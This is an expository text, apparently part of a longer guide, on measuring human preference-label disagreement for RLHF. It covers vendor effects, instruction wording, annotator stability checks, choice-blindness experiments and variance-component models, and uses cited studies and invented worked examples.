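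Preference labels can't be checked against an outcome, the way election polls can be checked against the vote. A developer can learn that vendor A's annotators choose concise answers more often than vendor B's, but not which vendor's labels are correct. Averaging labels across many vendors doesn't solve the problem if they all recruit similar people and train them on the same client's guidelines. Test questions with known answers can provide a benchmark for facts, such as whether a piece of code runs, but for matters of taste the "known" answer is only what the client prefers.

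### How vendors' practices can change labels

Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* describes collecting preference data well as one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model had been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Some vendor practices are public, but their effects on preference labels mostly have to be inferred.

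| Practice | Likely effect on disagreement within one vendor's labels | Basis for the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recruiting people from more varied backgrounds | Widens it | Inferred |
| Screening for agreement with the client | Compresses it | Inferred; OpenAI's figures point the other way |
| Training and shared discussion | Compresses it | Inferred |
| Hidden test questions with fixed answers | Compresses it | Inferred |
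| Pay per task | Widens it if people rush and guess | Inferred |
| Review by a senior worker | Compresses it within that worker's team | Inferred |
| Removing dissenting labels | Compresses it | Measured in the HelpSteer3 data |

The HelpSteer papers contain some of the more specific public information about vendors. Wang and colleagues report that more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions worked on HelpSteer3. For HelpSteer2-Preference, they describe how Scale AI sets pay according to the project, the skills required and the local cost of living, and runs discussion channels with trained moderators. They don't report how any of this affected the labels. When a moderator answers one annotator's question about a borderline case, the answer probably settles the case for everyone who reads it.

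The lower agreement among OpenAI's screened annotators is weak evidence that screening failed, since OpenAI didn't randomly assign people to the screened and unscreened groups. But it is a reason to measure the effect of screening rather than assume it.

The stage of a contract can also affect the labels. Lambert describes a typical contract as lasting six weeks, in which buyers expect to discard more of the early batches. The labels they keep therefore come disproportionately from people who have already received the client's corrections. A difference between one vendor's first week and another's sixth may reflect how much feedback each group has had.

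Hidden test questions can reduce disagreement within a vendor while widening the gap between vendors. Suppose 60% of recruits choose the concise answer 80% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 20% of the time. Together they choose it 56% of the time, and two random annotators disagree 49% of the time. The vendor then hides five test questions among the tasks, treats the concise answer as correct in each, and dismisses anyone who gets fewer than four right. About 74% of the first group pass, but fewer than 1% of the second. Those who remain choose the concise answer 80% of the time and disagree 32% of the time. A vendor with identical recruits and no test questions would report 56%, so the test alone would create a 24-point gap.

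*Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a 2025 study in which managers treated low agreement with other annotators as error, and rejected and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. Annotators who expect this have a reason to guess what the majority will say. Even removing people for inconsistency can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out highly inconsistent annotators, the majority harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

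Careless labeling moves preference rates toward 50%. If annotators guess on a fifth of their labels, a true rate of 80% appears as 74% and a true rate of 20% appears as 26%, while a rate of 50% doesn't change. If one vendor's rates are consistently closer to 50% than another's, with the largest gaps on lopsided pairs and none on evenly split pairs, that suggests the vendors differ in care. A shared taste for concise answers would instead move rates toward the more concise response.

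### Two comparisons of vendors on medical images

No public experiment appears to have given the same preference comparisons to several vendors. Contracts may be one reason, since Lambert notes that the default terms often prohibit buyers from releasing the data they buy. *Learning to Predict Usage Options of Product Reviews with LLM-Generated Labels* (2024) had two vendors, among other sources, label the same product reviews. But it evaluated the labels by how well models trained on them performed on a test set, so it provides little evidence about differences in what annotators prefer.

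Two larger comparisons come from medical imaging. Annotators outlined surgical instruments in video frames, and the researchers could score each outline against a reference. For *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022) had each of five providers annotate 234 frames four times under each of three sets of instructions, producing 14,040 annotated images. The annotators were 156 employees of four professional companies and 708 crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw only one set of instructions.

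The table counts severe errors, which are outlines that don't overlap the real instrument at all. The changes are relative to the row above.

| Instructions | Length | Median change in severe errors | Range across providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short text | 168 words | — | — |
| Longer text, including uncommon cases and counterexamples | 446 words | +0.4% | −31.7% to +14.8% |
| Longer text with example images | 961 words | −33.9% | −52.3% to −13.6% |

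Longer text alone made no significant difference, while the version of the instructions with example images reduced severe errors at every provider. That version also had more than twice as many words as the previous one, so the images may not explain the whole reduction. Still, a vendor that adds its own illustrated examples to a client's guidelines could change the labels more than one that adds another page of text.

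Adding images reduced severe errors by a median of 34.4% at the companies, but by only 13.6% among the crowdworkers. This doesn't show that the two populations learn differently, because the crowdworkers used a different annotation tool and annotated 4 images each, compared with 72 for each professional.

In a follow-up, *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) studied the companies' internal quality control, in which an experienced worker reviews the annotators' outlines and changes them where necessary. The client normally receives only the revised version. The study covered 57,648 annotated images and 34 reviewers at four companies. When reviewers had either of the longer sets of instructions, review did not change median accuracy at two companies and improved it by less than 2% at the other two. Giving the original annotators better instructions helped much more. Review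 did improve the outlines on some difficult images, such as those with dark or overlapping instruments. The share of images whose outlines reviewers changed varied greatly between companies.

These studies measure accuracy in medical imaging, and their effect sizes don't carry over to preference data. An outline can be right or wrong, but there is no reference for checking a preference, so a reviewer who changes one may replace the annotator's judgment with their own without being detected. A developer should therefore require the vendor to deliver the original labels and any revisions, and to keep the labels of people it dismisses.

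### A two-by-two test

When vendors and instructions change together, a simple comparison can't separate their effects. From 1972 to 1977, the General Social Survey and the Harris polling firm both asked about confidence in major institutions. Their results often disagreed, as Smith reports in *Can We Have Confidence in Confidence?*, but the questions were also worded differently, so the gap was not necessarily caused by differences between the survey organizations.

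The solution is to have both vendors use both sets of instructions. In this invented example, each vendor randomly assigns its annotators to one of the two sets. Everyone labels the same pairs of answers in the same interface, and the table shows how often they choose the concise answer.

| | Guideline 1 | Guideline 2 | Effect of the guideline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor A | 62% | 50% | 12 points |
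| Vendor B | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| Gap between vendors | 2 points | 2 points | |

Suppose the developer had bought labels only from vendor A under guideline 1 and vendor B under guideline 2. The rates would have been 62% for A and 48% for B, a gap of 14 points, of which 12 come from the guideline. If the vendors recruit in different countries, the gap could look like a large cultural difference. Swapping the guidelines would have reversed the gap, with rates of 50% for A and 60% for B, and B's annotators would have seemed to like concise answers more.

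The remaining 2-point gap between vendors may be chance. Suppose each of the four groups has 109 people who label 50 pairs each, the size calculated earlier for a wording test, and the intraclass correlation is again 0.05. The margin of error is then about ±2.5 points for both the average gap between vendors and the average effect of the guideline. That is small enough to detect the guideline's 12-point effect but too large to distinguish the 2-point gap from zero.

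The guideline might also have a different effect at each vendor. If vendor B's annotators had chosen the concise answer 58% of the time under guideline 2, the guideline would have moved them by only 2 points. Vendor A would then be 2 points higher than B under guideline 1 and 8 points lower under guideline 2, so no single number would describe the vendor effect. Perhaps B's trainers taught their own rules, which overrode the guideline. The developer could check this by asking for B's training materials. Small differences between the two guideline effects are hard to detect, because the margin of error on that difference is about ±4.9 points in a test of this size.

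A similar exchange would have helped with the HelpSteer3 data, in which the vendor changed along with the type of task. Scale AI could have labeled a few hundred of the multilingual pairs, and the vendor Translated could have labeled a few hundred of the English ones. The results would have shown whether the milder judgments in the multilingual data came from the vendor or the task.

### One population through two vendors

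Random assignment makes the comparison between guidelines fair, but nobody randomly assigned people to vendors, so even a large, precisely estimated gap between vendors may come from differences between their annotators. One vendor's annotators may be younger, more fluent in English, or more used to reading long technical answers. Jackman's largest house effect came from the Internet poll, whose participants had selected themselves, and the analysis couldn't separate the effect of answering online from that of who chose to answer.

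*Efficient scenario analysis in real-time Bayesian election forecasting via sequential meta-posterior sampling* (2025) describes an election model with separate terms for the polling house, the interview method and the population polled. A model can estimate these effects separately only if the factors vary separately in the data. If every vendor recruits from its own population, no statistical model can separate vendor effects from population differences without further assumptions. Adjusting for age, education and country can correct only for differences in recorded characteristics.

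The most direct test is to recruit one group of people and randomly assign half of them to each of two vendors. Each vendor trains, pays, supervises and reviews its half in its usual way, under the same client guideline. If the two halves' labels differ by more than chance would explain, the vendors' procedures caused the difference.

For example, suppose vendor A's own annotators choose the concise answer 60% of the time and vendor B's choose it 50% of the time. People from the shared group choose it 57% of the time at A and 55% at B. The vendors' procedures then account for about 2 of the 10 points, and the other 8 come from whom the vendors hire. This assumes that the procedures affect the shared group and the regular annotators equally. If the shared group had instead chosen the concise answer 60% of the time at A and 50% at B, the procedures could explain the whole gap, and the developer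 would have no evidence that the two workforces differ.

A vendor can distort the comparison by dismissing labelers, just as late exclusions can distort a wording test. The developer should therefore first compare the labels of everyone assigned to each vendor, including people the vendor later dismissed. Comparing only the labels each vendor would normally deliver then shows how much the dismissals add to the difference between vendors.

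Survey researchers have similarly split the interviewing for a single survey between two organizations. Smith describes two such studies, from 1954 and 1960. In both, the organizations got very similar results, but Smith cautions that organizations working together usually take special steps to coordinate. Vendors that know about a test may also take extra care. Rädsch and colleagues reduced this risk by running their experiments as part of a software company's ordinary annotation projects.

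The developer can ask each vendor to recruit from both countries and see whether people from one country choose concise answers more often at both vendors. If they do, a difference between the populations becomes more plausible, though it could come from how fluently people read the answers or how they understand the question rather than from their values.

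## Checking whether annotators' preferences are stable

Two groups of annotators can seem to differ even if neither would give the same answers a week later. To learn whether annotators' preferences are stable, data collectors have to ask the same people the same questions more than once. Survey researchers have argued for decades about why people change their answers, and their explanations require different tests.

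### Three explanations for changing answers

In 1980, an American election survey asked people about relations with Russia and about government services, then asked the same people again six months later. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only 45% to 55% gave the same answer both times, and that about 30% could have done so by chance.

The political scientist Philip Converse had proposed an explanation in 1964. In interviews about two years apart, roughly 13 in 20 people took the same side both times on a typical policy question, compared with the 10 in 20 expected from guessing. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and the rest had none and answered more or less at random. The term "non-attitudes" originally referred to these random answers. His model fit almost perfectly for one abstract question, about the roles of government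 and private business in housing and electricity. It fit other issues less well, perhaps because a few people had changed their minds.

Zaller and Feldman argue that most people have reasons to favor both sides of an issue. When asked about it, they average whichever reasons come to mind, which are more likely to be ones they have thought about recently. One teacher in their 1987 data emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. A month later, the teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention education. The teacher showed no doubt in either interview, which was common. Conflict between a person's comments across the two interviews predicted whether their answer would change, but conflict within one interview hardly did. So an annotator who sounds certain may still choose differently next time.

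The third explanation comes from experiments on gambling. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) describes a study in a Las Vegas casino that offered people two bets. One had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The other had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth nine chips on average. People chose the two about equally often, but when they had to name a selling price, about 88% asked more for the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet. People focus on the size of the prize when naming a price and on the odds when choosing. Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while answering, so what they prefer partly depends on how they are asked.

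The three explanations lead to different expectations about repeated and reworded questions. Some of these expectations are inferences. Converse's model, for example, concerns repeated questions, not reworded ones.

| Explanation | Same question again | Equivalent question in new words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-attitudes | Some people never change and the rest answer at random | More random answers, with no overall shift |
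| Sampled reasons | Each person varies around their own stable tendency | A shift toward whatever the new words bring to mind, mainly among people with mixed views |
| Constructed preferences | Answers may repeat, because the question draws attention to the same things | A shift that many people share, if the new version draws attention to something else |

Rewording a question doesn't always change the answers. *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (Zaller, 1990) found that reframing the issue in a question changed the pattern of support in two of four policy areas.

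Repeating a question once or twice can't separate the first two explanations. Suppose everyone leans 80/20 toward one side or the other, an example from Zaller and Feldman. When asked again, 68% of people would repeat their answer (0.8² + 0.2²). The same share would repeat it if 36% had fixed opinions and the other 64% flipped coins. If we ask three times, 52% give the same answer every time in both populations. A difference appears only with a fourth answer, when 15% of the first population and 24% of the second split two and two. Even three identical answers don't establish that someone has a fixed opinion, since 31% of the people who give them in the second population are flipping coins.

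### Similar items in two datasets

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable answers in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored AI responses to their own prompts. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100. An algorithm found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and the researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 136 of 683 PRISM pairs (19.9%) and 240 of 673 PluriHarms pairs (35.7%) were inconsistent.

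Many of these people had good reason to give different scores. The algorithm compared prompts, not responses. Of the 136 PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In most of the others, people gave different scores to different responses, as the task required. The PluriHarms total has a similar problem. It covers seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them Ghafouri and colleagues expected one prompt to get a higher rating. They later count 106 of those ratings as correct because they differed in the expected direction by more than 15 points, but the same 106 are also among the 240 inconsistencies.

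The figure for a typical PRISM annotator is also doubtful. Ghafouri and colleagues report that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. Their appendix lists a far larger pool of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The median probably comes from that pool, and so probably does the average difference of 23.7 points that they report alongside the 683 pairs. For the 683 pairs to have that average when four-fifths of them differed by less than 15 points, the rest would have to differ by about 59 points or more on average. PRISM participants score several models' responses to each prompt, so much of the larger pool may also consist of different responses to the same prompt.

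The best evidence from PRISM is 44 cases in which the same person gave the same response, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at both 87 and 54. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as confusion about the task and 1 as a real but unsettled opinion.

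These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often. The researchers selected them because they were inconsistent and don't report how many identical repeats got similar scores. The 57% classified as non-attitudes is therefore a share of the reversals, not of all labels. The classification also depended partly on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes, which that criterion nearly guarantees. Some scores may also have changed because different competing responses were on the screen.

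Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of the seven PluriHarms pairs to be equivalent requests in different words. On these three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points between the two wordings.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Differed by more than 30 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
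| Manipulating boron in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

The overall rate depends heavily on the choice of pairs. Nearly everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless, so few ratings could differ by 30 points. Without that pair, the rate is 23.2%.

Ratings changed differently in the other two pairs. On the app prompts, many people changed their rating, but the changes nearly canceled out, as they would if people varied at random. On the reactor prompts, the average rating fell by 14.9 points, so the wording moved people in a shared direction. In one reactor prompt, the user asked how to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms". In the other, the user asked how to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Ghafouri and colleagues see the same dangerous request in both, but a reader could think that the second user mainly wants more electricity.

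The app prompts aren't clearly equivalent either. One includes the phrase "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps. Under the researchers' criteria for a different pair, a stated intention to avoid harm should lower the rating. Nobody in PluriHarms rated an identical prompt twice, so we can't tell how much of the 16.7% would have occurred without a change in wording.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

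Ghafouri and colleagues removed annotators they judged inconsistent, which flipped 18.6% of majority harm labels. For each person, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, by the variation among random sets of that person's ratings, without using repeated questions. They counted a low ratio as consistent. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, so a careful annotator who distinguishes mild requests from severe ones will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all alike.

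People with low ratios also gave higher harm ratings (the correlation was −0.65). Ghafouri and colleagues infer that unstable annotators are more permissive. The upper limit of the scale could produce the same pattern. Suppose ten prompts have severities of 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 90, and the five most severe belong to one theme. A lenient annotator reports these numbers unchanged. A strict annotator adds 50 to each but can't go above 100, so all five prompts in the theme get 100. The strict annotator averages 85 and has a ratio of 0, while the lenient one averages 45 and has a ratio of 0.27, even though each would repeat their own ratings exactly if asked again.

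The reported effect sizes also need correcting. Average ratings differed by 13.2 points between the more consistent half of the annotators and the less consistent half, so removing one half would move the overall average by about 6.6 points, not the 13 given in the paper's abstract. To count flipped labels, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority. The majority flipped for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The published 18.6% seems to be the two counts added together (28 of 150). Keeping a random half of the annotators would also flip some close majorities, and a fair test would subtract those flips.

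### When people defend a choice they didn't make

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators with a trick from psychology. Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from Anthropic's data. After some choices, Wu showed them the selected response on a new page and asked for a written justification. Four times per person, Wu showed the rejected response instead, under the words "You selected this response as the better one."

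People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One participant had chosen an answer that referred to Venus to explain why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

These people may have had a preference even though they missed the swap. The page displayed only one response, so to notice the swap they had to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had just chosen. Someone can strongly prefer one text and still forget its wording. However, the justifications suggest that many people did remember something.

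| What the justification contained | Swaps |
| --- | --- |
| An explicit objection | 18 (9%) |
| Reasons that fit the response they had originally chosen | 69 (34.5%) |
| Reasons that fit the swapped response | 42 (21%) |
| Only general praise | 71 (35.5%) |

In the second row, people defended their original choice while looking at the other response. This is hard to explain if they had no preference, but it could happen if they skimmed the page and answered from memory. Only the 42 cases in the third row clearly show people adopting reasons for a response they had rejected, since anyone in a hurry could have given the general praise.

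Some people also noticed without objecting. All 18 objections came from 11 participants, and another nine described the swap in a questionnaire afterward. Those nine may have taken it for a technical error or decided it wasn't worth mentioning. Language models coded the justifications, with some manual checking, and counted a swap as detected only if the person explicitly said the response wasn't the one they had selected. The 91% therefore measures how often people didn't object, and the rate of not noticing must be lower.

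Showing people the original pair again a few days later would help separate the explanations. If they chose their original response as often as they did for pairs that were never swapped, their preference was stable and they had only forgotten their earlier choice. If they chose at random for both kinds of pairs, they probably had no preference. If they moved toward the swapped response, the swap had changed their preference. Wu notes that this has happened in earlier experiments with faces and political attitudes, but leaves repeated testing to future work.

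### Could it be inattention?

A simpler explanation for all these results is that annotators don't pay attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and that the inconsistencies depend on content and wording. The PRISM cases only weakly support their reply, because 18 of the 44 involve greetings and other small talk, where we expect people to pay the least attention.

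The gambling experiments are a better answer. Economists suspected that people reversed their preferences because they had no reason to concentrate, so the economists raised the stakes, placed the money on a desk in front of participants, and let participants say they were indifferent. The reversals persisted. According to Slovic, researchers eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotators usually work without any of these, but choosing between gambles is very different from comparing chatbot responses. The experiments show that attentive people can reverse a preference, but not how often annotators do.

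A collector can test for inattention directly by including some pairs in which one response is obviously better. Suppose an annotator has a firm preference about every pair but guesses on a share g of the labels. The chance of choosing the same response twice is

0.5 + 0.5 × (1 − g)²

If inattention were the only reason annotators repeated just 68% of their choices, they would have to be guessing on 40% of the labels, and they would choose the worse response in 20% of the obvious pairs. If they instead get 98% of the obvious pairs right, inattention can't fully explain the changes in their other choices, unless they pay much less attention to the harder pairs.

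### Does random variation average out?

Another objection, that instability doesn't matter because random changes cancel out over thousands of labels, is partly right. If each person varies randomly around a stable tendency, averaging many labels will recover the average tendency, and a reward model can learn from it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on such weak preferences can be defensible.

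Averaging across annotators doesn't remove an effect that shifts their answers in the same direction. More annotators would have made the estimate of the 14.9-point gap between the reactor prompts more precise, but wouldn't have made the gap smaller.

Averaging also hides whether people differ from one another. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of the time. Everyone might choose it with 70% probability each time, or 70% of people might always choose it and 30% never. Two randomly chosen people agree 58% of the time in both cases, but a person asked twice agrees with themselves 58% of the time in the first case and 100% in the second. A developer who builds a personalized model for the first population would be fitting random variation.

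The best use of repeated items is to compare how often annotators disagree with their own earlier answers with how often they disagree with each other. If the two rates are the same, the data contain no evidence of stable differences between annotators. If annotators disagree with themselves much less often, something stable about them affects their answers, although it may not be their values.

### Running a stability check

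Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. In their example, repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. For more demanding projects, they suggest repeating 20% to 30% of the items after one to two weeks. Annotators can remember their first answer after a short gap and have time to change their minds over a long one.

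The collector should choose the repeated items at random within each type of content. Repeating only the pairs that already look suspicious would make annotators seem less stable than they are. The repeats should include a few obvious pairs, and annotators shouldn't know which items they have seen before.

The second session can test wording and position at the same time. The collector randomly assigns half of the annotators to the original question and half to an equivalent one, and swaps the positions of the two responses in a random half of each annotator's repeated pairs. The session should take place after the main labeling, so that the second wording can't influence the first set of labels. The table contains invented results. Each cell gives the share of repeated pairs on which annotators chose the same response again.

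| | Same positions | Swapped positions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same question | 80% | 74% |
| Reworded question | 72% | 66% |

People changed 20% of their answers even when nothing else had changed, a baseline that PluriHarms lacks. Rewording accounts for another 8 points and swapping positions for another 6. Without the baseline, the collector might have attributed the full 28% change rate to the new wording. Detecting a drop from 80% to 72% in unchanged answers takes about 440 repeated judgments in each cell if they are independent, and more when each person provides several.

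Swapping the positions of the two responses when a comparison is repeated also reveals whether an annotator is choosing by position. Someone who always picks the response on the left will look perfectly consistent if the positions stay the same, but will reverse every choice if they are swapped.

The collector should also count the changes in each direction. If 40 people switch from the shorter response to the longer one and 40 switch the other way, the changes look random. If 70 switch one way and 10 the other, and the group given the original question has no such imbalance, the new wording has changed people's choices.

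Choosing equivalent wordings takes some care. Ghafouri and colleagues accept "Is this response helpful?" and "Does this response assist the user effectively?" as a valid pair, and reject a pair whose second question also asks whether the response is complete. They also accept a pair in which one question asks how harmful a prompt is and the other asks how dangerous it is. This pair is more doubtful, because a racist joke can be harmful without being dangerous, and an annotator could rate it differently on the two questions without being inconsistent.

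These checks measure a group's stability more reliably than an individual's. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest 15 to 20 repeated items per person. With 20, the estimate for someone whose true repeat rate is 70% has a margin of error of about ±20 percentage points. If the collector requires at least 14 matching answers out of 20, about 6% of people who guess on everything will pass, and about 9% of people with a true repeat rate of 80% will fail. If 5% of items are repeats, each person must also provide 400 labels to include 20 repeats. When annotators label only 50 pairs each, the collector can estimate the stability of the whole group but can't reliably identify its unstable members.

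### Why a consistent misreading passes

In the earlier example of the user who has just lost a job, annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative choose one answer, and those who take it to mean supportive choose the other. Each will make the same choice if asked again next week or shown the answers in swapped positions. Rewording the question, for example to ask which answer helps the user more, won't change their choices either, because each annotator will understand "helps" the way they understood "helpful."

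Both kinds of annotator therefore pass every check, and their disagreement looks like a real difference in values. An equivalent rewording keeps the original's ambiguity, so it can't show that annotators are resolving it differently. To detect this failure of measurement invariance, the collector still needs the interviews and narrower questions from the wording test.

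## Estimating how much disagreement comes from the instrument

Wording tests, vendor exchanges and repeated items each isolate one cause of disagreement. A collector who combines them can estimate how much each cause contributes by fitting a *variance model*. In this model, each label is a sum of effects, such as the item's content and the annotator's strictness. The part of the total variation that comes from one effect is its *variance component*.

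In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) propose a model of annotation in which a label depends on the item's true value, the item's difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and temporary conditions such as fatigue. For subjective tasks, they add each annotator's own view of the particular item. In their example, one person calls "You're being ridiculous" offensive every time they see it, and another never does.

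### Four annotators and one instrument

Chew and colleagues applied the model to VariErr, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four annotators decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained why. Two months later, the same annotators judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was.

| Outcome | Variance between items | Variance between people | Other terms |
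| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A label differs from the consensus | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.05 between two ways of counting errors |
| People later reject their own label and explanation | Close to 0 | 1.41 | — |
| A judge accepts a label and explanation | 0.94 | 1.16 between judges, 0.02 between labelers | 0.23 between pairings of labeler and judge |

These variances are on the log-odds scale, where the unexplained part of a yes-or-no outcome has a variance of 3.29. Differences between people therefore account for 30% of the variation in whether people reject their own work, but only 2% of the variation in whether labels match the consensus. Chew and colleagues conclude that disagreement in VariErr reflects stable differences between annotators, not just difficult items.

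The evidence for this is mixed. The 1.41 means that some people disowned their earlier labels more often than others, perhaps because they were less consistent or more self-critical, and the 1.16 means that some judges were stricter. Chew and colleagues also give a formula for recognizing individual interpretations, in which the labeler and pairing terms should be much larger than the item term. Here the labeler term is 0.02 and the pairing term is 0.23, while the item term is 0.94. In four of the 16 pairings, people judged their own work, so a tendency to approve one's own explanations would increase the pairing term.

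Four people are also too few to estimate how much annotators vary. Even if we knew each person's tendency exactly, the 95% interval would run from about a third of the estimate to about 14 times it. For the estimate of 1.41, that is 0.45 to about 20.

All four annotators also used the same instrument. If one took "follows from" to mean "must be true" and another took it to mean "is probably true", their disagreement would appear in the model as a stable difference between annotators, even though one more sentence in the instructions might have removed it. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that their annotator terms may combine several causes, and that two people may agree because they learned from the same guidelines. Separating these causes requires changing the instrument.

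### What a single instrument hides

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, treats any measurement as one of many equally acceptable measurements. The ideal result is a person's average over all of them, called the *universe score*. For preference data, the acceptable measurements include those made with other reasonable instruments, so a difference in universe scores persists when the instrument changes, as a genuine value difference must.

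Shavelson and Webb (1981) give an example from psychiatry in their review *Generalizability Theory*. Two interviewers each spoke to 20 survivors of a disaster, and two raters scored the survivors' anxiety from the interviews. Differences between survivors that held across interviewers had a variance of 1.84. The interaction between survivor and interviewer, which is how much a survivor's relative score depended on who asked the questions, had a variance of 1.82. With only one interviewer, the researchers would have combined the two and reported a variance between survivors of 3.66, about twice the true 1.84 that held across interviewers.

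Brennan (1992), in a teaching module also titled *Generalizability Theory*, uses a writing test to illustrate the same problem. Each person writes essays on three prompts, and two raters score every essay. If the tester wants to draw conclusions about writing in general, the test has a reliability of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the tester only cares about these three prompts, the interaction between person and prompt counts as part of the person's true score, and Brennan's formulas give a reliability of 0.88 for the same scores. An analyst with labels from only one instrument is in the second case, and can easily mistake a reliable measurement of how people respond to that instrument for a reliable measurement of what they value.

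### Adding the instrument to the model

A fuller model for a harm rating is:

rating = overall average + item + person + person by item + instrument + instrument by item + instrument by person + occasion and residual

Each term needs its own kind of data.

| Term | Example | What the data must include |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Item | Everyone rates bomb instructions above a rude joke | Several annotators per item |
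| Person | One annotator rates everything 10 points higher | Many items per annotator, shared with other annotators |
| Person by item | One annotator is always harsher about gambling advice | The same person rating the same item more than once |
| Instrument | Everyone gives higher ratings under one wording | Random assignment of people to instruments |
| Instrument by item | "Dangerous" lowers ratings of insults but not of chemistry questions | The same items under every instrument |
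| Instrument by person | A new definition changes one annotator's ratings but not another's | The same people under several instruments |
| Occasion and residual | The same person gives 40 one week and 55 the next | Repeats with nothing changed |

In a *crossed design*, every annotator rates every item under every instrument. Shavelson and Webb note that Cronbach and colleagues recommended crossed designs in most cases because these designs let researchers estimate all the components. Few collectors can afford to cross a whole dataset, but crossing a subset of items and annotators is enough.

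A study can use a crossed design and still show each annotator only one version of the instructions at a time by holding two sessions a week or two apart. The collector randomly assigns people to one of four sequences: instrument 1 twice, instrument 2 twice, 1 then 2, or 2 then 1. The first session alone is an ordinary wording test, since no one has seen a second version yet. Across both sessions, the instrument's effect is estimated by how much more ratings change among people who switch instruments than among people who repeat one. If switching from 1 to 2 has a different effect from switching from 2 to 1, the first instrument may have influenced ratings in the second session.

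### A worked example

Suppose annotators in such a study rate the harmfulness of AI answers from 0 to 100. We compare only ratings of the same item, because differences between items aren't disagreement. The invented variance components are 60 for person, 120 for person by item, 10 for instrument, 30 for instrument by item, 40 for instrument by person, and 140 for occasion and residual. They sum to 400, so a single rating has a standard deviation of 20 points.

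The collector doesn't know these numbers in advance but can recover them by comparing pairs of ratings. Effects that two ratings share can't make them differ, so half their average squared difference equals the sum of the components they don't share.

| Two ratings of the same item by | Half the average squared difference | Components included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same person, same instrument, two sessions | 140 | Occasion and residual |
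| The same person, different instruments | 220 | 140 + 10 + 30 + 40 |
| Different people, same instrument | 360 | 140 + 60 + 120 + 40 |
| Different people, different instruments | 400 | All |

Changing the instrument for the same person raises disagreement from 140 to 220, so 80 of the 400 points, or 20%, are tied to the instrument. Changing the person as well raises it from 220 to 400, so 180 points, or 45%, are differences between people that are stable across instruments. The remaining 140 points, or 35%, are disagreement that occurs even when the person and the instrument stay the same.

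Of the 80 points tied to the instrument, 40 come from shifts that affect everyone, because different people differ by 360 under one instrument and by 400 under two. Shifts on all items account for 10 of those points, and shifts on particular items account for 30. The other 40 points come from people reacting differently to the change of instrument. With two instruments, the 10-point component corresponds to a gap of about 4.5 points between their overall averages. A wording test that compared only those averages would detect 10 of the 80 points.

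If the collector had used only one instrument, the total would have been 360, and 220 of it (61%) would have looked like stable differences between people. Only 180 (50%) would remain if the instrument changed. The person component would have appeared to be 100 instead of 60 because it would have included people's reactions to that instrument.

The variance components can also help a collector decide how to spend a budget. Suppose the collector wants the average rating of one answer to reflect reasonable instruments in general. With 100 annotators under one instrument, the standard error is √(40 + 360/100), or 6.6 points. Hiring 1,000 annotators reduces it only to 6.4. Dividing the original 100 among four instruments reduces it to 3.7, because the instruments' effects partly cancel.

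The statistical model leaves out the possibility that a person reacts to a change of instrument only on certain items. The calculation above would count such reactions in the instrument-by-person term, and they may be common. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, asked AI models about outcomes such as shutdown or memory loss, using five question formats and repeating each question five times. Of the variance that distinguished one model's preferences from another's, 87.6% depended on the combination of model, format and outcome, and 12.4% held across formats. The main analysis included only five AI models and no people, so these percentages don't apply to annotators.

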